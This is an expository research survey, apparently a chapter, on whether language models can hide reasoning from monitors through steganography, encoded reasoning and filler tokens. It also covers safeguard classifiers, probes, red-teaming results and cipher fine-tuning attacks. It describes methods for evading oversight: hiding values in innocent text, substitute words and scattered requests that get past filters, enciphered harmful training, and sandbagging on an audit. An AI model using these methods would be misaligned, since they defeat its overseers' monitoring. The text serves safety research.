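Suppose a model has to add up 1, 0, 1 and 1, going back to 0 whenever the total reaches 2. The running totals are 1, 1, 0 and 1. In steganographic messaging, the prompt supplies these totals and the model only has to hide them in an innocent-looking text. In encoded reasoning, the model works out the totals itself. It writes each one in a code, without trying to disguise the code, and reads it back to work out the next. In steganographic reasoning, the model does the same calculation but hides every total in a text about something else.

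| Ability | Calculates as it writes | Looks innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | No | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes |

A monitor can detect encoded reasoning without decoding it, just as a count of characters per token reveals Base64. Hidden messages are harder to detect and could carry a secret from one model to another. Invisible Unicode characters are one crude way to send them, but normalisation removes these characters. A model that can only hide results it already has can't do any more reasoning as a result. Steganographic reasoning would let the model do additional reasoning in text that looks ordinary to the monitor.

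### Ciphers and forbidden words

In an earlier study, *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that the models lost accuracy when they reasoned in any but the simple ones. The jailbreak tests showed that strong models can read an encoded question with little loss of accuracy, so reading a cipher is evidently easier than reasoning in it.

However, training can lead even a small model to develop a simple code. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and subtracted a penalty whenever the model's reasoning contained certain words. The penalty simulated a developer's attempt to remove undesirable language from the reasoning. In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters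 had to track a coin through a series of flips without naming its two sides. In successful runs, it learned to use single letters for the sides and otherwise reasoned as before.

To check whether the model used these letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning for it. The model still got 98% of the answers right after a neutral opening, but 55 or 56% when the opening always gave the same letter for the first flip. We would expect about that score if the model reads its own code, since a fixed letter is wrong roughly half the time.

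In a multiplication task, the list of forbidden terms grew to about 70 entries. The model switched from one synonym to another and eventually used a Unicode look-alike of a forbidden symbol, the same kind of substitution that people use to evade filters. In a third task, the penalty covered the names of characters in a story, and the model also learned to encode names that had not appeared in training.

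Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic, but it is encoded reasoning in the sense above. Their monitor only searched for strings, and a person would have understood most of the substitutes immediately. The experiments are better evidence against penalising words in a chain of thought than evidence that models can deceive a capable reader.

### Testing the three abilities side by side

Schulz and colleagues compared all three abilities under the same conditions. They switched off the model's chain of thought and studied its answer instead, so that a model's poor control over its own reasoning could not explain a failure. Each test of steganographic reasoning had three parts:

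1. An ordinary request, such as a question from a real chatbot conversation or a short maths problem.
2. A hidden calculation, done one step at a time.
3. A code for recording each intermediate result in the answer. Most of the codes used the surface form of the text, such as its formatting, and left its meaning alone.

Schulz and colleagues removed the last line of the model's answer, which gave the result of the hidden calculation, and gave the rest to a monitor, GPT-5-mini. The monitor rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that something in the answer served another purpose, and they counted ratings up to 3 as covert. At least 94% of ordinary answers met this threshold, as did at most 4% of answers with obvious insertions, except for one subtler kind that passed 15% of the time. The monitor did not have the codes, which would have let it read most of the hidden values directly.

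One hidden calculation was a running total like the one above. A model can compute such totals for many positions at once internally, so a correct result does not prove that it used the text it wrote. The other was a shell game, in which the model tracks a ball under one of five cups through a series of moves. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth can't do this internally for arbitrarily long sequences and must eventually write down where the ball is.

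#### With instructions and examples only

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight models a description of the code, two worked examples, and ten values to record. Several models succeeded at hidden messaging. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, encoded 87% of the values correctly with an average suspicion rating of 1.2. In steganographic reasoning, almost every model was either accurate or covert, but not both. The first few values were correct, and the rest were no more accurate than chance.

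The models probably worked out the first few steps internally and then hid the results, which is only hidden messaging. The final answers in the shell game support this. No model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately, and only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning.

An earlier study had reported that hidden reasoning raised GPT-4.5's accuracy slightly, from 72.1% to about 75.6%. Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven comparable models because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They found that the instructions for the code explained the hidden task better than the ordinary prompt did. Adding that explanation to the ordinary prompt, without asking for any encoding, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. Two models still gained something from one of the codes, but their text did not contain the right values. Better answers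 alone are therefore poor evidence of hidden reasoning.

#### With reinforcement learning

They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and rewarded it for correctly encoded values. When the code had to be hidden, they reduced the reward as the monitor's suspicion rose. In one version they supplied the code, and in another the model designed its own. The table shows the share of values encoded correctly; guessing would give 50%.

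| Ability | Supplied code, five values | Model's own code, ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Near perfect almost at once | 98% within 100 steps |
| Steganographic messaging | Near perfect in about 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps |
| Steganographic reasoning | 69% at step 760 | 54 to 59% from step 100 to step 280 |

The 69% again reflects a few early values followed by guesses (two correct values and three guesses would average 70%). Suspicion of the answers fell from 6.2 to 1.0, the lowest possible score, so the model had learned to hide something even though it hadn't learned to calculate with it. The monitor's penalty can't explain the difference, because messaging carried the same penalty.

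#### With finished examples

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance. Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the model answers in which every value is already encoded correctly. Schulz and colleagues trained six models this way and counted the training steps each needed to encode 95% of the values correctly. For models that never reached 95%, the table gives the final accuracy.

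| Model | Running totals: messaging | Running totals: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 (50%) |
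| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 (36%) | – | – |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations, where it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures, Qwen on the shell game and Inkling, are weaker evidence than the others because those models received only twice the training that messaging needed.

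Qwen's progress on running totals was also very uneven. It produced no fully correct sequences until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% were correct until about step 9,500. The share of correct sequences then passed 90% within roughly another 900 steps. A developer who tested the model at step 9,000 would have found almost no ability and could easily have concluded that the model would not learn the task.

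### A cover task full of arbitrary choices

The results changed completely when the ordinary request was a knapsack problem, in which the model must pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The model was prompted to try several random packings and report the best. Since it doesn't matter which packings the model tries, its choices can carry hidden values without spoiling the answer.

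Given only examples, GPT-5.5 correctly encoded all 24 steps of a hidden calculation. It got the final result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without a written trace (guessing gives 50%). The other eight models failed. On a nine-step version, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's encoding accuracy from chance to 100% in about 20 training steps.

That training rewarded every hidden value, which no developer would do by accident. A more realistic version rewarded only the final result of the hidden calculation. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 steps, but one with 397 billion parameters got every final result right by step 30. It also filled in all the hidden intermediate values without being rewarded for them. Its encoding was not yet well hidden when training ended, with a suspicion rating of about 4, but the rating was still falling.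 The prompt had supplied the code, so this result does not show that a model would invent one from so little feedback.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because a model has to decode the previous value, calculate the next, encode it and continue a sensible answer, all in one pass through its layers. Random packings remove the need to continue a sensible answer. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

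Ordinary work by AI agents is also full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, so these choices deserve particular attention from monitors. A developer might remove some of them by automatically renaming variables or reordering lists, as normalisation does for characters. Schulz and colleagues did not try this. These changes would have to happen while the model is still writing to interfere with its reasoning, because cleaning a finished transcript doesn't change what the model read back as it wrote.

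### Does the model use what it wrote?

Schulz and colleagues tested whether the successful models calculated with their hidden values by changing one value partway through an answer and letting the model continue. A model that reads its trace should carry the error forward, while one that calculates internally should return to the correct values.

In the two knapsack models trained by reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. In Qwen trained on running totals, between 2.5% and 45% of the later values followed an error in one of the first four values, and the share rose with each position. When the error came later, 80 to 95% followed it. The model could apparently redo three or four steps internally but relied on its hidden notes beyond that. Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct values more often than Qwen, so two models with the same training can differ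 in how much they depend on what they write.

Schulz and colleagues regard this as good but not conclusive evidence. A planted error puts a model in a situation it did not encounter in training, and the test only shows which value the model uses when the written and internal values disagree.

The experiments were also intended to show the most that models could learn, not how likely they are to learn it in practice. Instructions, worked examples and simple calculations made the task easier than real concealment would be. The results might still underestimate the risk, because an easier code that works in any text may exist and because the most capable models received only prompts, not training. In each kind of experiment on the knapsack task, only the more capable model succeeded.

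### Paraphrasing as a test

A developer who doesn't know the code can still try to destroy it by having another model reword the reasoning. This should preserve the meaning but remove a code based on formatting or word choice. A drop in performance would then suggest that the original model had relied partly on the code.

Rewriting the text while the model is reasoning is the most direct way, but it tends to confuse the model. In an informal trial by Anthropic, merely asking a model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without any rewriting, lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, therefore relied on retraining:

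1. Collect 10,000 correct pieces of maths reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on 1,500 attempts at maths problems.

The two copies scored almost the same, so the model probably didn't rely much on hidden codes in its maths. In reply to a question about how much the test could have missed, Roger gave a rough upper limit. If paraphrasing removes a share r of the code and accuracy falls by g, the code's total contribution is at most about

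g / r.

Roger thought that paraphrasing had removed at least 20% of any code that depended on the form of the text. If so, the measured difference of about 1.4 points means that such a code contributed at most 7 points, whereas written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. A difference of 5 points would have been alarming, because the code could then have contributed up to 25.

The calculation depends on r. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that r can be close to zero. They trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications and to make a decision from each summary. The decision depended entirely on nationality, so a model that could read the code was always right, while the financial facts alone gave about 70% accuracy. They planted six codes, two for each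 place where a signal can be hidden, and rewrote the summaries with either a light prompt adapted from Roger's or a more aggressive one.

| Where the code sits | Correct decisions, original | After light rewriting | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, code 1 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, code 2 | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, code 1 | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, code 2 | 100% | 50% | 52% |
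| Meaning, code 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, code 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Light rewriting fully removed only one code. Heavy rewriting disrupted all four codes that relied on form or wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure, a twelvefold error. Neither had much effect on codes carried by the meaning itself, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve. One such code presented the same fact as a strength for some applicants and a weakness for others.

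Both outcomes of the test are therefore ambiguous. Equal performance may mean that there was no code or that the code survived paraphrasing, and a drop may mean only that paraphrasing removed useful content. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes deliberately and examined only the rewriting step, so their results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail on codes that arise in ordinary training. Maths reasoning probably also offers fewer ways to encode information in the meaning of the text than loan summaries do. Roger's result is still reassuring about the model and problems in that test, but much less so about others.

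### Measuring hidden information by its use

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that compares how much the same text helps two readers, since hidden information is useful only to a reader who can decode it. The Receiver is the model under suspicion, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The measure doesn't require anyone to find or remove the code.

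Both readers answer a question chosen by the auditor, once with the text Z and once without it. If U is the best average score a reader can reach, the information that the reader can use is

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers,

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel),

and dividing it by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap,

1 − I(Sentinel) / I(Receiver).

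This is 0 if the text helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the Receiver.

In a coin-flip task like Skaf and colleagues', one model learned to reason with four code words. Access to this reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that could decode two of the four words gained 37 points from the same text. The gap was therefore 15 points, and the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. For a Sentinel that could decode none of the words, the normalised gap was 0.92, so it gained only about 4 points.

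The measure can also show that an indirect signal is not secret. In another version of the loan task, a model learned to write about applicants of one nationality in a negative tone and those of another in a positive tone. A search for mentions of nationality would have found nothing. But an untrained Sentinel and the Receiver could both use the tone to predict decisions with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A monitor would still have to look for the right pattern to notice the discrimination.

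For the six planted codes, the Receiver outperformed the Sentinel by 27 to 52 points, including on the two codes that were carried by meaning and that paraphrasing missed. One of these gaps was too large because the Sentinel had trouble with an unfamiliar style. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2% when it first rewrote the summaries in its own style. A positive gap can therefore result from the Sentinel's difficulty with the text, even without a hidden message. Comparing several Sentinels helps to distinguish the two causes.

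The size of the gap also depends on the question being asked. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in some maths reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. A Sentinel could still use the numbers to solve the maths problem, so the gap for that question stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the question was whether the text contained a remark about being under evaluation. An auditor who asks only about the official task could therefore miss a message about something else.

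In practice, the auditor also needs questions with known answers and a safe way to see how the model responds to the text. The measure misses information that the model will use only later. A model that recognises the test could answer badly on purpose, shrinking its apparent gain and closing the gap.

The measure can help improve monitors as well as test them. Letting a Sentinel reason for longer narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code words more often. Anwar and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite encoded reasoning so that the Sentinel could use it, penalizing rewrites that changed the Receiver's answer. This nearly eliminated the gap on the coin task. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, and Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden information than those based on GPT-5. A monitor related to the model it watches may be better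 at reading that model's codes, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

### What is known about models in use

Schulz and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They give three possible reasons: current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have poor control over it, and steganographic reasoning is hard to learn. Their experiments address only the third. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, supports the second by reporting low control across the frontier models it covers.

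Strange language is easier to find. The Chinese-language article *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads frontier models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Words such as "marinade" and "vantage" became much more frequent during training than they are in normal English. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and an unclear meaning the rest of the time. The article's explanation is that nothing in training requires a chain of thought to be standard English, so models develop a kind of shorthand. Anwar and colleagues show a similar passage from OpenAI's o3 and say that it could be either harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Reading alone can't settle this, so a researcher would have to replace the odd words and see whether the model's later steps change.

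*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on how readable their models' reasoning is, though they define readability differently. It proposes an average score from 0 to 4 for how well a person could follow the reasoning unaided. Such a score should reveal a drift into private shorthand, but it would not detect steganographic reasoning, which by definition reads like ordinary text and could get the best score.

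*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models can use filler, fixed strings with no relevant meaning, to do extra computation before they answer. In Roger's 2025 experiments, a model that counted to 3,000 before answering did no better than one that answered at once. The two studies used different models and methods, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a negative result still holds for newer models. Filler contains no encoded message, so a monitor that is better at interpreting text would not help, but probes of the model's internal activity might.

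Recent evidence suggests that the conditions that made written reasoning useful to monitors are weakening. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give models more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. AISI's pre-release testing of models suggests the same trend.

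The absence of known cases is therefore only moderately reassuring. It is most reassuring about complicated hidden reasoning in ordinary prose, which even deliberate training often failed to produce. It is less reassuring about long agent transcripts with many arbitrary choices, since a model can quickly learn to encode information in these choices and a monitor that doesn't know the code may find nothing unusual. Schulz and colleagues could not afford to apply the same training pressure to frontier companies' models, and would like those companies' safety teams to do so.

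## Checking prompt, answer and internal activity together

Most of the checks described so far read either a prompt or an answer, so they can miss an exchange in which neither looks harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues found two such weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In the first, a user scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, and the model put them together. In the second, the model answered in substitute words, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. A classifier that reads only the answer can't work out a substitution explained only in the prompt, although it can decode Base64.

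### Reading the answer with the prompt in view

An exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier processes the new tokens in small batches, using the prompt and the earlier part of the answer as context. The service stops the answer if the classifier's score gets too high. The classifier reuses its calculations for earlier text, so each batch adds little computation.

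Checking the prompt and answer together helps with both weaknesses. A scattered request often becomes visible once the model starts to answer, because the model reassembles the pieces, often in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. Substitute words are also easier to recognise next to the prompt that introduced them. But the extra information doesn't make the exchange classifier better at reading codes, so it won't be enough if the model can follow a code that the classifier can't.

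Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model. They trained it on artificial examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results below cover only those subjects. An ordinary prompt classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too, so the exchange classifier needed no special training for its role. It cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers, which used a smaller model to check answers.

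### A first stage that escalates instead of refusing

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂.

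The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, matching the share the paper reports. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer model and more efficient software in the second stage account for a factor of three in that reduction, which leaves about 1.8 for the two-stage design.

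A false alarm in the first stage uses some computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the first classifier can raise a fair number of false alarms as long as it misses few attacks. A miss is more serious, because the exchange never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. That protects against attacks similar to those in the tests, but less certainly against new ones.

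### Probes on the model's internal activity

Since the first stage dominates the cost, the obvious next step is to make it almost free. A probe does this by reusing the hidden states that the model computes anyway. For token t, let hₜ be the list of numbers in the model's hidden states. The probe calculates a score zₜ and a probability pₜ that the exchange is harmful:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b and pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

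Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The probe has the same form as the simple spam classifier described earlier, except that its weights apply to the model's internal numbers instead of to tokens. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes probes' efficiency to their reuse of numbers the model has already computed, and cites evidence that probes often detect trouble earlier than classifiers that read text.

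A single odd token can produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the last M tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M (with m = M).

The window was M = 16 tokens long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 8. The single token would give a probability of 99.97%, but the average is −2.3, which gives 9%. If all sixteen tokens score 2, the probability is 88%. Averaging favours steady evidence over isolated spikes. Shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

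Training has another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph and then diverge. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph, because half the examples containing it carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position in proportion to

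e^(z̄ₜ / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1, as in their experiments, a position that scores 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can then call the opening harmless without penalty, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal. That matches the way the system works, since one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

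The test of the probe used about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts had played no part in training. Every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the lightweight first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its attack success rate was about 1.4% when it used every layer of the model and higher when it used fewer.

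Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's verdicts were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' were with each other. The phishing campaign showed the same advantage of independent checks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the test data, so the exact success rates may be slightly overstated, although equal weights did almost as well.

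The final system uses the probe as its first stage. For the exchanges that the probe escalates, about 5.5% of traffic, it computes

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives a drop in average compute from 0.43 to about 0.055, or roughly eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues report the same factor, and a 40-fold reduction compared with using the exchange classifier alone. But the two checks are independent only after escalation, because an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the text classifier.

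### How much the red-teaming counts show

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four systems by paying people to attack them. Participants had to find a method that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model marked each answer against a list of points, and an answer succeeded if it earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. The researchers classed a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

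The table shows the results, with a 95% interval for each rate. The intervals assume that the number of vulnerabilities follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 100 | 0.073% |
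| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is 2.1 times lower than the older system's (the paper says 2.2), but a count of two can't support much precision. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce 4.2 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding two or fewer would then be

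e⁻⁴·² × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2² / 2) ≈ 0.21.

If the exchange classifier were no better than the old system, it would still have produced a result this good about one time in five. The interval for the exchange classifier's rate extends from nearly zero to the upper end of the older system's interval. Cunningham and colleagues would have needed roughly two million queries against each system to distinguish two such rates reliably.

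Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat firmer evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If their true rate were the same as the older system's, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance between 4 and 5% of the time. The data suggest a real improvement over separate classifiers, but give almost no evidence about which of the three is best.

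These calculations are also generous because they treat queries as independent. One skilled participant may send thousands of related queries and find several vulnerabilities from the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues also made other changes between tests. Before testing the two-stage system, they changed the rewards, gave participants practice questions and replaced four of the eight target questions. The systems protected different models, though the researchers argue that the classifiers matter more than the model they protect.

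The time needed to find an attack is an incomplete measure of robustness, because attacks also differ in how many of the eight questions they get the system to answer. Four methods got the oldest system to answer all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. One method did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. On the two-stage system, participants needed an average of 33 hours per high-risk vulnerability, but none of their methods got all eight questions answered. An estimated 1,736 hours of testing on the final system produced one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and also didn't yield answers to all eight questions.

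Such universal methods may exist even if a paid programme finds none, since outside experts with automated tools did find some for the two-stage system. Automated attackers have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission for all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had run for weeks to months. An hour of testing in 2025 therefore gave much weaker evidence of safety than an hour with the best current tools would.

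The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first version in 2025, but above the rates for the exchange and two-stage classifiers. The new system's clear advantage is that it uses less compute. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false positive rate can't be much above that but might be lower. It is also an average over all users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably see more wrongful refusals than other people.

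### Would a probe see past the spelling?

Probes can be expected to be less sensitive to spelling than text classifiers. A text classifier has to recover a damaged word by itself, while a probe reads the hidden states of the model that will answer, which has often reconstructed the word in its early layers. If the model recovers enough of a misspelled request's meaning to help with it, the evidence of harm should be somewhere in those states.

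A probe can miss a damaged request because it measures one direction in the hidden states, usually learned from clean text, and the evidence may lie elsewhere. In the experiments on scrambled words, the hidden states for fully scrambled words never came as close to those for the original words as the states for lightly scrambled words did, so a probe might well handle light damage but fail on heavy damage.

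Some probes don't even transfer between collections of ordinary prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on a model with 4 billion parameters scored 99.6% on the collection of harmful prompts it was built on, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two others. A second probe, built on a different collection, fell from 98.8% to 7.5% and 11.9%. The paper suggests that such probes learn surface patterns of their training prompts instead of harmfulness. Anthropic's probe was trained on much more varied data and did well on attacks by new people, so the problem is probably not inherent in probes. But a good score on data like its training data isn't evidence that a probe detects meaning.

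A direct test would set a probe and a text classifier to the same false positive rate on clean text. It would then give both the same harmful and harmless requests, in clean and altered forms, and record which altered requests the model understood. On those requests, a probe that responds to meaning should catch almost as many harmful ones as it does in clean text, while the text classifier should catch fewer. Requests the model didn't understand would provide little evidence, because there may be nothing for the probe to detect.

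Repeating the test at every layer would be even more informative. If word recovery explains the probe's advantage, the advantage should appear only after the layers where recovery happens, and blocking recovery should remove it. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate their results by type of alteration. Their finding that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes is consistent with this explanation, but many other differences between the two could also produce it.

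### Probes on models that have learned a cipher

The closest published test uses ciphers instead of misspellings. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer could use this to teach a model a code and then harmful behaviour in that code, without putting any readable harmful text in the training data. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of such models and of models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins.

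All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B. Smaller models reasoned too poorly in the ciphers to be useful for the test, and even the large one couldn't produce harmful answers in two of the more secure ciphers, which Youstra and colleagues dropped. They trained one linear probe on the hidden state at the last token in layer 32, using examples from four cipher models and four ordinary ones. They then tested it on new prompts, including some in three ciphers new to it: a letter substitution with a new key, a new variant of a code that hides words in lines of verse, and a grid cipher from a new family.

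The table gives the share of harmful enciphered prompts that each check detected. The two language models had instructions to look for ciphers, with examples.

| Check | Verse code (in the probe's training) | New verse code | New letter key | New grid cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate frontier model | 45.8% | 80.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
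| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4% | 88.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 100.0% | 99.3% | 96.8% | 99.5% |

On the models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time. Its advantage on ciphers comes entirely from the verse codes, which look like innocent poems. The separate model could detect that a string of scrambled letters was suspicious, but it let through more than half of the prompts in one verse code. Both language models did better than the probe on the new letter key. The probe's accuracy there was 96.8%, below the "over 99%" in the paper's abstract.

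Youstra and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the probe detects harm regardless of the encoding. The test can't establish this, because every enciphered prompt in it was harmful. A probe that flagged all enciphered text would have scored perfectly on these prompts, and so would a probe that only detected whether a model had been trained on a cipher, since only those models received enciphered prompts.

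Another of their experiments increases this doubt. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it greatly. The improved probe may have learned to detect harm in enciphered text, or only to detect ciphers. Either way, the first probe's poor results on text that the model could certainly read count against the simplest version of the argument about spelling.

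Youstra and colleagues also found many directions in the model's hidden states that separate harmful from harmless prompts. They found the best one, removed it, and repeated the search. Each of the first 100 directions separated the two groups perfectly. This could mean that the model represents harm in many ways, or that the two groups differ in much besides harm. At least some of the directions are connected with harm or refusal, because pushing the hidden states along them changed the model's reply to a harmful question in plain text but not its reply to a harmless one.

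Another method examines the model once instead of monitoring every message. An introspection adapter is a small addition that trains a model to describe behaviour it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested an adapter on nine models that had learned harmful behaviour in a cipher, although the adapter had not been trained on enciphered text. The models mentioned the behaviour in only 7 to 28% of their raw answers. A further step condensed the answers into a list of the five most likely behaviours, which included the right one in 57.8% of runs and at least once for seven of the nine models. That rate is too low to rule out harmful behaviour in a model, but a provider could use the method to choose which models to investigate.

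### Translating internal activity into words

A probe tests for one thing that its developers chose in advance. Newer tools are designed to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. The reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

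The tool is attractive for obfuscated text because its descriptions might name a request's subject in plain words even when the request is encoded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one. They confirmed such findings with other methods, which is important because the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or understandable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, a problem that monitors of written reasoning also face, but the descriptions became more informative during training.

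In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic now considers such tools urgent. Like OpenAI, Anthropic expects text-only monitors to miss more as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support production monitors at Anthropic, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. That position is sensible because the published evidence shows that the tools can find problems but not how often they miss them.

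### What a fair test needs

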